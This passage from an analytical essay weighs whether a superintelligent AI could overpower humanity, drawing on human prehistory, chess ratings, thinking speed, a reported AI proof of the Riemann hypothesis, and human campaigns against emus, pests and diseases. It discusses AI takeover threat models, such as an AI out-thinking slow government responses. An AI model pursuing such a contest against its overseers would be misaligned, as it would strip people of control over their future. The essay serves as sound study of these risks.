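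David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, makes a similar objection more bluntly in his book *Better without AI*. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes his claim that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Chapman says powerful technologies began to build up only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution without any increase in innate intelligence. He adds that the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't require better brains either. He thinks we mostly don't know what part intelligence plays in science and technology, so he objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us in power as we are beyond chimpanzees.

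### What foragers could already do

Chapman's dates are hard to reconcile with how far foragers spread. Boyd and colleagues report that people lived in Australia by 45,000 years ago, at the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and near the southern tip of South America by 13,000. Wild chimpanzees still live only in tropical Africa.

Many large animals died out after people arrived. North and South America each lost more than two-thirds of their genera of large mammals around the end of the last ice age, while Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer. Hunters could have caused these extinctions without killing animals in huge numbers. If a species could grow by at most 2% a year and hunters killed 3% a year, a population of a million would be gone in about 1,400 years. But the climate in the Americas was also changing quickly, so it is hard to separate the effects of hunting from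 those of climate.

Australian researchers disagree even more sharply. For over 40 years, a cut in the leg bone of an extinct giant kangaroo counted as evidence that people had butchered the animal. New scans showed that someone cut the bone after it had fossilised, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in 2025. The palaeontologist Michael Archer, who helped make the original claim in 1980, says in UNSW's *Not hunters but collectors* (2025) that he was wrong. The Western Australian Museum adds that many species vanished long before humans arrived and that others lived alongside people for thousands of years.

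The Jerusalem Post, however, quotes the climate scientist Gifford Miller, who says burned eggshells at many sites show that people cooked the eggs of *Genyornis*, a giant flightless bird. Other researchers dispute which bird laid the eggs. Supporters of the human explanation also argue that if the extinctions took only a few thousand years, archaeologists should expect few traces of the killing. That may be true, but it makes their view harder to test. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that people caused the extinctions, but it doesn't show that the climate did.

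New Zealand is a much clearer case. Polynesian settlers arrived in about 1300, and all nine species of moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries. No great change in climate explains the extinctions. The settlers gardened as well as hunted, but they had no metal, writing or states. People with simple technology could therefore wipe out whole groups of large animals, almost certainly without intending to.

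Neanderthals are a more difficult case for the view that brain size explains power. Their brains were as large as ours, and they lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Modern humans didn't replace them completely, since most people outside Africa today have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals may also have already been struggling with small, inbred populations and an unstable climate.

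Modern humans did not always have an advantage over Neanderthals. Some lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but they vanished from the area, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards. Lewis and Laland note that early modern humans and Neanderthals made the same general type of stone tool. Something had changed by the time modern humans moved into Europe. Larger networks of people with better equipment are a plausible explanation, though a late change in the brain would also fit.

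Foragers had far more power than Chapman allows. But they had spears, fire and sewn clothing, which they had learned to make from other people, so the evidence counts against his dates more than his explanation. The Neanderthals' disappearance also suggests that one group may displace another without being as far ahead of it as humans are of gorillas.

### From one clever machine to a population of them

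If humans owe their power to billions of people and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, a single AI system could outthink any individual and still be weak against humanity as a whole.

Unlike Alice, an AI begins with much of what humanity has written down, because developers train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* add that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas copying an AI may take minutes. In the kayak example, copying makes *p* almost exactly 1, since the copy has every skill the original had. Grace's best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If she is right, explaining human power by culture makes AI look more dangerous than explaining it by individual intelligence does.

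This reply has limits, because copies still need some way to share new discoveries, and a false belief will spread as easily as a true one. Identical copies may also make identical mistakes. The *N* in Henrich's formula is the number of learners whose results vary, so a million systems that all fail in the same way would add little more than one system would.

If the philosopher Magnus Vinding is right that the step to culture happens only once, a better form of culture might also add fairly little. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope's essay on human evolution, gives reasons to doubt that anyone can settle this yet. Animals could already pass on what they learned, for instance by imitation, so the decisive change may have been the chance discovery of a particular idea or form of language. If so, nobody could say with confidence that AI has already had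 its equivalent.

Grace also argues that Bob's power depends on whether others employ him, pay him and listen to him, and that people could refuse to do any of these for an AI. She expects companies to sell most of what AI produces, which would add it to the technology society shares and send the income to the owners, leaving the AI with no private technology. This is less reassuring where a company uses its models to develop their successors, as METR found Anthropic doing, because much of that knowledge stays inside the company.

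Written knowledge also leaves a great deal out. Franklin's men didn't learn to hunt seals through the ice from their library, and the Polar Inuit couldn't rebuild a kayak just by remembering that kayaks had existed. Grace's examples of unwritten knowledge include habits, skills that people pick up directly from one another, and the knowledge built into a factory, which even its owner may be unable to explain. Advanced science depends on such knowledge too. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone; they needed contact with someone who had already made one work.

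An AI could acquire some of this knowledge as people do, by working alongside those who have it, and could learn more from recordings, sensors and its own experiments. Every copy could then use what one system learned in a factory, if its developers had built a way to share it. How soon AI acquires this knowledge depends partly on how many workshops, laboratories and offices people let it into.

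## The size of the gap: apes and humans, humans and AI

Being easy to copy is one of several advantages an AI could have over people, and writers disagree about how far ahead these advantages could put it. Some expect a superintelligence to be further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees. Others think the gap would be of a less serious kind, because humans, unlike chimpanzees, can already reason about almost anything. Nobody can settle this by measuring the gap, because intelligence has no agreed scale, but it is possible to look separately at speed, understanding and how much room for improvement particular tasks leave.

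### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture of a very large gap comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. He first describes the scale of intelligence most people have in mind, a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He then draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The two humans almost touch, and the line continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

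Yudkowsky (2006) argues that all humans are close together in intelligence because of how genes spread. Suppose a complicated piece of the brain needs ten genes, and half the population has each of them. Only one person in 1,024 (2 to the tenth power) would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour that piece. Complicated machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone already has nearly all the genes it needs. People therefore have the same basic brain and differ in fine adjustments, and Yudkowsky concludes that the range from village idiot to Einstein is "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human.

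This is a good argument that human brains have similar designs, but similar designs can perform very differently. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's favourite example of a genius, had a brain less than twice the size of an average person's but did far more than twice as much science. If fine adjustments can make that much difference, people may vary widely in what they achieve even though their brains are built alike.

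In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. Computers could beat a human novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. Chess also has a numerical scale, the Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating ever reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600. On these figures, the best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner and about 700 below perfect play, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture.

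The figure of 3,600 is shaky, since the strongest programs are already rated about that high on lists that rank only computers. Chess is also probably a draw with perfect play, which limits how often even a perfect player can beat a good defender. Vinding accepts that one game can't represent all abilities. Still, the history of computer chess is evidence against the idea that a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range will reach the top almost at once.

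In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he added that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. His concession concerns only how long AI takes to cross the range of human intelligence. AI could cross that range slowly and still go far beyond it.

Yudkowsky and Soares have also become wary of ranking AI on the same scale as animals. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn against saying that a language model has reached the stage of an insect or a small mammal. Training a language model is too different from natural selection for such rankings to mean much.

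### What physics allows

The physical limits of brains are easier to measure. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that compares brains with electronic hardware:

| | Brain | Electronic hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching | About 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second | 10 million |
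| Fastest signals | About 120 metres a second | Light, at 300 million metres a second | 2.5 million |
| Largest width for a 10-millisecond round trip | About 60 centimetres | About 1,000 kilometres | 1.7 million |

The last row matters because a mind can work as a single unit only if its parts can exchange signals quickly. Signals would take a long time to cross a brain much wider than 60 centimetres and return, even if an animal with such a brain could be born and get enough food. A computer could be the size of a dwarf planet before it had the same delay. Bostrom adds that an adult brain may store about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone.

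Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Such a mind could do a year's worth of human thinking in about 31 seconds, as the blog post *what is singularity* (2010) calculates, and a century's worth in less than an hour.

No current AI thinks a million times faster than a person, and the speed of a chip is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about the chips of the early 2020s, explains why. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Producing a token takes around 200 large, successive multiplications. Each needs about 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 clock cycles, if the chip is to work efficiently, so the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second. A commenter on the post converts this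 to about 20 words a second, compared with one for a fast typist. Specialised chips have since become much faster, but AI's speed advantage is still far less than a millionfold.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure in between. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement, they assume that reproducing the work of one nerve impulse takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations. Transistors can switch about a billion times a second and neurons can fire about 100 times, so the hardware would still be 10,000 times faster than the brain. They stress that this is a rough indication of what physics allows, not a prediction about simulating neurons, and today's language models fall far short of it.

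### Why speed is not quality

In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce one human insight. Yudkowsky agrees that speed has limits. He ranks better design as the most powerful way to improve on a mind, followed by greater size and speed, and then by a larger number of minds. He says that humans don't owe their position to having the fastest neurons, and he wouldn't count sped-up humans as superintelligent.

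But much progress depends on earlier discoveries, so adding more people does little to hurry it, while a fast mind could fit many such steps into a short period. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity, for example. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is that discoveries had time to build on one another.

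How much faster thinking would help depends on the field. Particle physicists wait years for new accelerators, and Yudkowsky expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated about getting time on a telescope. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, since almost its only limit is how fast mathematicians think. He thinks most research is closer to mathematics than one might expect. Laboratories usually close at night so that the staff can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the main constraint.

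Yudkowsky pictures a fast AI as a whole fast-thinking civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection. He objects to picturing it as a spirit trapped in a statue, unable to do anything with its thoughts. The civilisation would spend much of its time waiting, but it would use that time to look for quicker ways to act. His correction is reasonable, though it assumes that quicker ways exist. Some experiments can't be sped up, such as following patients for ten years after an operation.

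### Steps that happen only once

Vinding's main argument would apply even to a very fast AI. He accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but thinks two differences matter far more. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them state and test ideas about things they can't see, such as the age of the universe. They also have technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, and Vinding calls each a step from zero to one.

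Nobody can repeat the step from lacking an ability to having it. Before physics existed, no one could calculate where a planet would be in a thousand years. Now anyone with the right training can, and the best possible mind could only make the answer somewhat more accurate. Biology went from having no theory of evolution to having a good one, and later improvements are unlikely to matter as much. Humans once used only the energy in their food. They now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and a successor could only increase that amount.

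Vinding adds that both steps came through slow cultural change, long after the human and chimpanzee lines had separated. He concludes that a better brain in one machine is unlikely to produce a comparable change by itself, so people who reason from the comparison with chimpanzees overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly surpass everyone else. He doesn't think this justifies complacency about other risks from AI.

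The argument is persuasive about knowledge that is nearly complete, such as the motion of the planets. It is less persuasive about power, because large differences in quantity can decide a conflict between two parties who have both taken the step. Crossbows and cruise missiles are both products of cumulative technology, but an army with crossbows would lose to one with cruise missiles. Vinding also has to assume that no comparable step lies ahead. Yudkowsky suggests one, the ability of a mind to rewrite its own code to give itself a new way of thinking about each problem. People can't do anything like this with their brains, and nobody knows how useful it would be.

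### Understanding a greater mind in outline

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, thinks people can understand much about minds far more capable than their own, because they can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general from fields such as computer science, psychology and the study of animals. He was replying to a claim that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand people, he argues, because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract.

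The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tests this on an extreme case, a computer built around an entire star. Physics limits how much it could compute in the star's lifetime. If there were several, the speed of light would set the minimum delay in messages between them, and game theory would help predict how programs inside them would compete for resources. Chimpanzees have no comparable knowledge of human politics.

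The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any being could understand. In his view, other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with computers.

Yudkowsky discusses a fictional version of this view from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which a theorem guarantees that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, and no superintelligences exist. The theorem resembles a real result in computer science, that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation given enough time and storage. Yudkowsky answers that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. With unlimited paper and patience, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, following rules one at a time, but the understanding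 of linear algebra would be in the paper, not in the person.

It would also take far too long. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, a person doing one operation a second would need about 30 million years to work through one second of von Neumann's thoughts. Deutsch could object that blindly following rules is not what he means by explaining. But even if people can eventually understand everything, an opponent may act before they do.

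People can also understand a mind in outline without knowing what it will do. Naam can calculate how much computing a machine around a star could do, but not what it would compute. Hanson and Naam are right that even this outline puts people in a far better position than goldfish. People can work out in advance, for example, that a superintelligent opponent would need energy and hardware, and they can watch who is buying them.

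### How much room each task leaves

An AI can be far better than people at a task only if the task can be done much better than people do it. Grace calls this room for improvement headroom and points out that it varies widely between tasks. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. Forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Some difficult tasks also have little headroom. The weather is chaotic, meaning tiny measurement errors grow quickly, and Grace doubts that AI will forecast it much further ahead than people can.

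Grace expects more room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. Most people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains have trillions of connections, and it was no surprise that machines could do much better. She suspects that she thinks about economies with mental habits meant for thinking about water. She also expects room for improvement where doing a job twice as fast is twice as good and thinking is the slowest part. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the things that matter, but says this isn't obvious.

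In one sense, contests leave little room for improvement. If two companies both write better advertisements, the effects may cancel out and neither gains. But success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so a party that pulls ahead can keep winning even when the total prize never grows. Military and political conflicts are at least partly like this.

### People with tools

The size of the gap also depends on which humans one compares with the AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human power comes largely from technology, so AI should be compared with people who use tools, including AI tools, rather than with unaided people. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple software, because chance limits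 how accurate any forecast can be.

Grace makes much the same point with the example of an AI that could make pictures by itself. It would have seemed amazingly fast compared with an artist in 2015, but it might hardly have been faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. If people keep getting AI's abilities as tools, independent AI systems may never have an overwhelming lead over them.

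An independent system would keep some advantages even then. It could take the final purpose of the work into account at every stage, without stopping to consult a separate tool. Grace compares this to being good at mental arithmetic, which helps with quick decisions in a shop but matters less when choosing a mortgage, because there is time to fetch a calculator. She therefore expects independent AI to have the largest advantage in fast exchanges and changing situations, and the smallest in large, slow projects such as advanced science. People also have a reason to prefer tools if they can't tell what an independent AI's goals are.

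This reply works as long as the person contributes something. If the tool does nearly all the thinking, the person may only slow it down, and a company whose competitors have stopped waiting for human approval will be tempted to stop waiting too. The reply also depends on people being able to trust the tools, which come from the same developers and the same kinds of training as the systems they are supposed to match.

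Greater numbers don't automatically make up for the difference either. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from strong young players. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months. He was apparently reading the team's discussions, which makes the result weaker evidence. The game does show a disadvantage of working as a group, since people who plan together have to communicate, and an opponent may be able to listen.

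### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A recent event tests both views. Mathematicians had not been able to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

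This fits the view that abilities far beyond those of the best humans are possible. Generations of very able people had worked on the problem, using computers for much of the last century, and an AI got further than an expert working alongside it. Yudkowsky's account of speed would lead one to expect this in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for observations or experiments. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about medicine or engineering.

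Other parts of the story fit Vinding's view. A person had posed the question, and many people understood it well enough to know what would count as an answer. They could also confirm the answer, because the proof's 17 million lines were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of proved results, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People who rely on such a check need to make sure that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works, but they don't have to follow the proof itself. No chimpanzee could ask a human a mathematical question or confirm the answer.

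People can confirm a proof without understanding it. Someone who read Lean for eight hours a day at ten seconds a line would need about 16 years to read 17 million lines. Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned about this sort of success in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were using famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a stand-in for the goal of understanding it.

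Some understanding may follow quite quickly, though. A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed it too. Reading it at the same pace would take about a month. This supports Deutsch to some extent, since a proof that nobody could have read was followed within five days by a version that a determined person could read.

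Mathematics, however, is the easiest case for people to check. A proof is either valid or not, and a fairly simple program can check which. If an AI recommends a business strategy or a military plan, people have no comparable program to show whether it will work or whether the AI has left out something important. They can test parts of it and ask other experts, as they do with human advisers, but they can't expect the same certainty.

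### Losing to an opponent one understands

For control, then, the more important gap is between how well the two sides can get their way when they want different things. A party can lose such a contest without finding its opponent at all mysterious. The distance that looked short in Vinding's chess comparison is a good example. In the Elo system, a player who is *d* points weaker has an expected score of

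1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If perfect play rates 3,600, Carlsen would be 718 points behind and would expect about 1.6 points from a hundred games. He knows all the rules, and he could probably work out afterwards where he had gone wrong in many of the games, but he would still lose nearly all of them.

This also means that the AI need not be further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that a strong lead in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage. It also may not be, because people would begin with the power stations, the armies, the computers the AI runs on, money, allies and legal rights. Grace says she knows of no reason to assume that any difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh advantages like these. Even a perfect chess player will lose to a decent amateur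 after giving away enough pieces at the start.

The human ability to understand things in outline is most useful before such a contest begins. People can foresee that they might lose control, test AI systems before relying on them, and keep some decisions for themselves. Once the contest starts, speed may matter more than understanding. Yudkowsky asks when AI will start to act faster than governments, which need weeks or months to respond, and then faster than individuals, who need seconds or minutes. If a government took a week to respond, an AI that thought 20 times faster than people would have the equivalent of 20 weeks to think. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have more than 190 years.

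## Emus, mosquitoes and rats: less intelligent organisms that thrive or do harm

We can test whether the smarter party usually wins by comparing species of different intelligence that live side by side. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees and mice. But elephants and gnats barely compete, so it isn't clear what winning would mean. Chimpanzees do come into conflict with less intelligent predators, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that leopards and lions quite often kill them. Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, concluded in 1991 that leopards might be the chimpanzees' leading cause of death.

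The post suggests that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold. One commenter puts the threshold at making better weapons than other animals' natural ones, and another at building shelters and storing food. Humans passed both long ago, so a fairer test of the threshold claim is how well they have done against species they tried to defeat.

### Three soldiers and 20,000 emus

In late 1932, about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia. Emus are flightless birds that can stand over six feet tall and run at about 30 miles an hour. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans, and they asked the government for machine guns. The government sent Major G.P.W. Meredith with two gunners, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds.

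The emus scattered into small groups and kept out of range. When more than a thousand approached an ambush near a dam, the soldiers killed 12 before a gun jammed. They then mounted a gun on a truck, which could not keep up with the birds. In the first week the soldiers fired 2,500 rounds and killed about 200 emus, according to the historian Murray Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*. Garner Gore (2016), in *Looking back*, gives a range of 50 to 200.

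The army withdrew, returned a few days later and stopped for good on 10 December. Meredith reported 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds a bird, and claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes Johnson's objection that nobody could have known how many birds the soldiers had wounded. Johnson also thinks the guns probably increased the crop losses, because the fleeing birds trampled the wheat.

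Even if the figure of 986 kills is right, the soldiers killed only about 5% of the emus in the district. But Australia sent only three men against the emus, after sending hundreds of thousands to the First World War. The campaign shows that a small effort with unsuitable weapons can fail against much less intelligent opponents, but it is little evidence of what a determined government could have done.

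### Bounties and a fence

Hunters working for bounties killed far more birds. They claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, and Garner Gore reports that about 284,700 emus died in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960. He calls the bounty the most effective measure but says Australia's emu population remains stable. The Manawatu Standard's *Concern in Western Australia* (1935) reported that thousands of emus were invading the farms again in September 1935 and that farmers were again asking for machine guns. Twenty years later, *The vermin bonus system in Western Australia. Part 1* (Gooding, 1955) still listed emus among the state's most economically important vermin.

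Western Australia's pest-control agency came to doubt that bounties worked. *Bounty systems in vermin control* (Whitehouse, 1976) found almost no documented success anywhere. The number of emus handed in between 1928 and 1956 did not depend on how much the state paid for them. Many animals killed for bounties would have died that year anyway. As a species becomes rarer, the survivors are harder to find, so the payment has to rise. Hunters who earn their living from a pest also have a reason not to eradicate it. In Michigan, some people claimed bounties on fake woodchuck scalps they made by sewing ears onto scraps of pelt.

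Some of these failures came from conflicts among people rather than from any strength of the animals. The hunters and the government wanted different things. An AI system that worked through many copies with the same aim might not have this problem, though rival systems with different owners could have it.

A fence worked better than guns or bounties. Popular Science reports that the state spent £52,000 on 135 miles of fencing around its wheat districts, and that the fence now runs for nearly 850 miles. It restricts emus effectively but also disrupts the migration of other native animals. In *The Management of the Emu Dromaius novaehollandiae in Western Australia*, the state's Department of Fisheries and Wildlife concluded in the 1970s that emu damage in the lower south-west was too small to justify a government programme to destroy the birds. The department expected emu numbers in the south-west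 to fall as farmers cleared the land, but it found that emus in the dry country north of the fences had "benefited enormously" from the water that ranchers provided for livestock.

In the nineteenth century, settlers with muskets, dogs and fire wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island. On the mainland, birds from the interior could replace the ones that hunters killed.

### Mosquitoes and malaria

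Malaria is far more serious. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in its December 2025 report that there were 282 million cases in 2024 and 610,000 deaths, mostly of young children in Africa. A single-celled parasite causes the disease and certain mosquitoes carry it from person to person, but neither organism does anything that most people would call planning.

In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign eliminated the disease in many countries, but mosquitoes evolved resistance, money ran short, and the WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Mosquitoes in much of Africa now resist pyrethroids, the standard insecticides on bed nets, and some parasites there partly resist the main drug used to treat malaria.

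People have nevertheless stopped malaria in many places without getting rid of the mosquitoes. The United States eliminated the disease in 1951 but still has mosquitoes that can carry it. Draining swamps, screening windows and treating the sick stopped the disease from spreading. Worldwide, the malaria death rate among people at risk has roughly halved since 2000. Much of the remaining toll reflects poverty and weak health services, so it is a poor measure of what humans could do if they all treated malaria as an emergency.

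### Rats and bacteria

Rats live on what people throw away. Jonathan Auerbach, a statistician, estimated in 2014 that New York had about two million of them, far fewer than the popular figure of eight million. Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked at complaints and inspections in 16 cities and found that rat numbers were rising in 11, with larger increases in cities that had warmed more. Cities can poison rats, but as long as there is food in the bins, survivors and rats from nearby soon refill the empty burrows.

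People usually succeed when they try to eradicate introduced animals from islands. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, against rats, goats, cats and other species, and found that 88% had succeeded. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait, and in 2018 the project's leaders declared the island free of rodents for the first time in more than two centuries. The mainland Canadian province of Alberta has also stayed almost free of rats, but only because inspectors have patrolled its eastern border since the 1950s.

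Bacteria are harder to defeat because they evolve so quickly. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the chance of a copying error at any one letter of the DNA is about 1 in 5 billion per division, so ten billion divisions would produce an average of about two errors at every position in the genome. A human gut holds trillions of bacteria. If a one-letter change can protect against a drug, some bacterium probably has it before the patient takes the first pill, and the drug then kills that bacterium's competitors.

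Baym and colleagues (2016) filmed this process on a plate more than a metre long, with bands of antibiotic that grew stronger towards the middle. The bacteria stopped at each band until a mutant got through, and in less than two weeks they were growing in 1,000 times the dose that would have stopped their ancestors. Worldwide, bacterial resistance to drugs caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only patients who would have lived if the drugs had worked.

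### Smallpox and the screwworm

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO began an intensified campaign against it in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War.

The smallpox virus was tiny and multiplied fast, but infections were easy to find because it lived only in people and nearly everyone it infected developed an obvious rash. Health workers could vaccinate everyone near each case, with a vaccine that gave long protection and stayed effective in hot weather. By contrast, malaria parasites can persist in people who feel well, and many dangerous bacteria also live in animals, soil or healthy people.

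The New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, was a different kind of problem. Nobody could find every fly. The American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed releasing huge numbers of sterile males, because a female screwworm usually mates only once and would waste that mating on a sterile partner. His simple model starts with a million wild females and as many wild males, and adds two million sterile males in each generation:

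| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males for each wild male | Females that mate with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | Fewer than 1 |

The model assumes that each successful female only replaces herself, although real flies can do more than that. Still, it shows why the method worked where bounties failed. Hunters have to search harder as animals become rarer, but wild flies find the sterile ones themselves, so the same number of sterile males has a larger effect as the population shrinks.

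The fly was gone from the United States by 1982 and from Mexico by 1991. By 2006 the programme had pushed it back to Panama, where aircraft kept releasing sterile flies as a barrier. The barrier failed in 2023, and the screwworm reached Mexico again in November 2024. By September 2025 it was less than 70 miles from Texas.

### Surviving, doing harm and having control

In all these cases, a less intelligent organism can survive or do harm without having any control over people.

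| Organism | Does it survive? | Does it harm people? | How far do people control its future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emus | Yes, in stable numbers | It damages crops | Largely |
| Malaria mosquitoes | Yes | Hundreds of thousands of deaths a year | In some regions |
| Rats | Yes, with rising numbers in many cities | They spread disease and spoil food | On islands, much less in cities |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | Over a million deaths a year | Only partly |
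| Smallpox virus | Only in laboratory stocks | No longer | Almost completely |
| Screwworm | Yes, in part of its old range | It kills livestock and sometimes infests people | While the releases continue |

Emus survived the machine guns, but people still decide where they may live. In January 1973, the Western Australian government declared an open season that let landholders shoot emus in 40 districts, and it allowed them to kill emus by any means in another 73.

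Malaria has shaped where people settle and how armies fight, but the parasite that causes it can't bargain by withholding infection. If humans were to an AI as mosquitoes are to humans, they might do it serious damage and still be unable to bargain over their future. The persistence of pests shows that the smarter party doesn't always get its way, but not that a weaker party can keep control of its own affairs.

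### Why pests last and large mammals don't

Fast breeding explains a good deal of this. Suppose a population would multiply by *R* each year if nobody hunted it. It shrinks only if hunters kill more than this share of it every year:

1 − 1/*R*

A rat population that could multiply tenfold would survive any cull of up to 90%. Elephant populations grow by about 7% a year at best, so they could not sustain an extra 7% loss each year. The fastest-growing human populations grow by just under 4% a year. Coyotes breed much faster than elephants, and Whitehouse cites a model in which killing 75% of them every year would take slightly more than 50 years to wipe them out.

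Small bodies also help, since a rat can live in a wall and needs very little food. Rapid evolution protects mosquitoes and bacteria against poisons that at first kill nearly all of them. People have none of these advantages. They usually have one child at a time, take well over a decade to mature, and depend on large, visible supplies of food and water. They can invent a new defence in days instead of waiting for a mutation, but an AI that thought much faster could respond with new attacks.

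The mammals that breed slowly and need a lot of space have done badly under human dominance, and prehistoric hunters had already removed many of the largest. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated the total weight of all living mammals:

| Group | Weight in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock and other domesticated mammals | About 630 |
| Humans | About 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | About 40 |
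| Wild mammals on land | About 20 |

People alone weigh nearly 20 times as much as all wild land mammals combined. In a 2025 paper, Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The total weight of wild mammals has more than halved since.

Cattle are also large and slow to breed, but together they weigh more than all humans combined. They have multiplied because people eat them, milk them and control their breeding, so a species' numbers are a poor guide to how well its members live.

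Unlike most threatened mammals, humans are extremely common and live almost everywhere. That would protect them against many local disasters, but it doesn't guarantee their survival. The Rocky Mountain locust was small and bred fast, and it formed swarms of trillions in the 1870s, yet nobody has reliably recorded a living one since 1902. People had tried to kill it for years, but farmers probably wiped it out unintentionally by ploughing and flooding the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

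### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

Some critics think the ape argument concentrates on the wrong relationships. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with conflicting aims usually settle into one of three arrangements that aren't catastrophic for either side.

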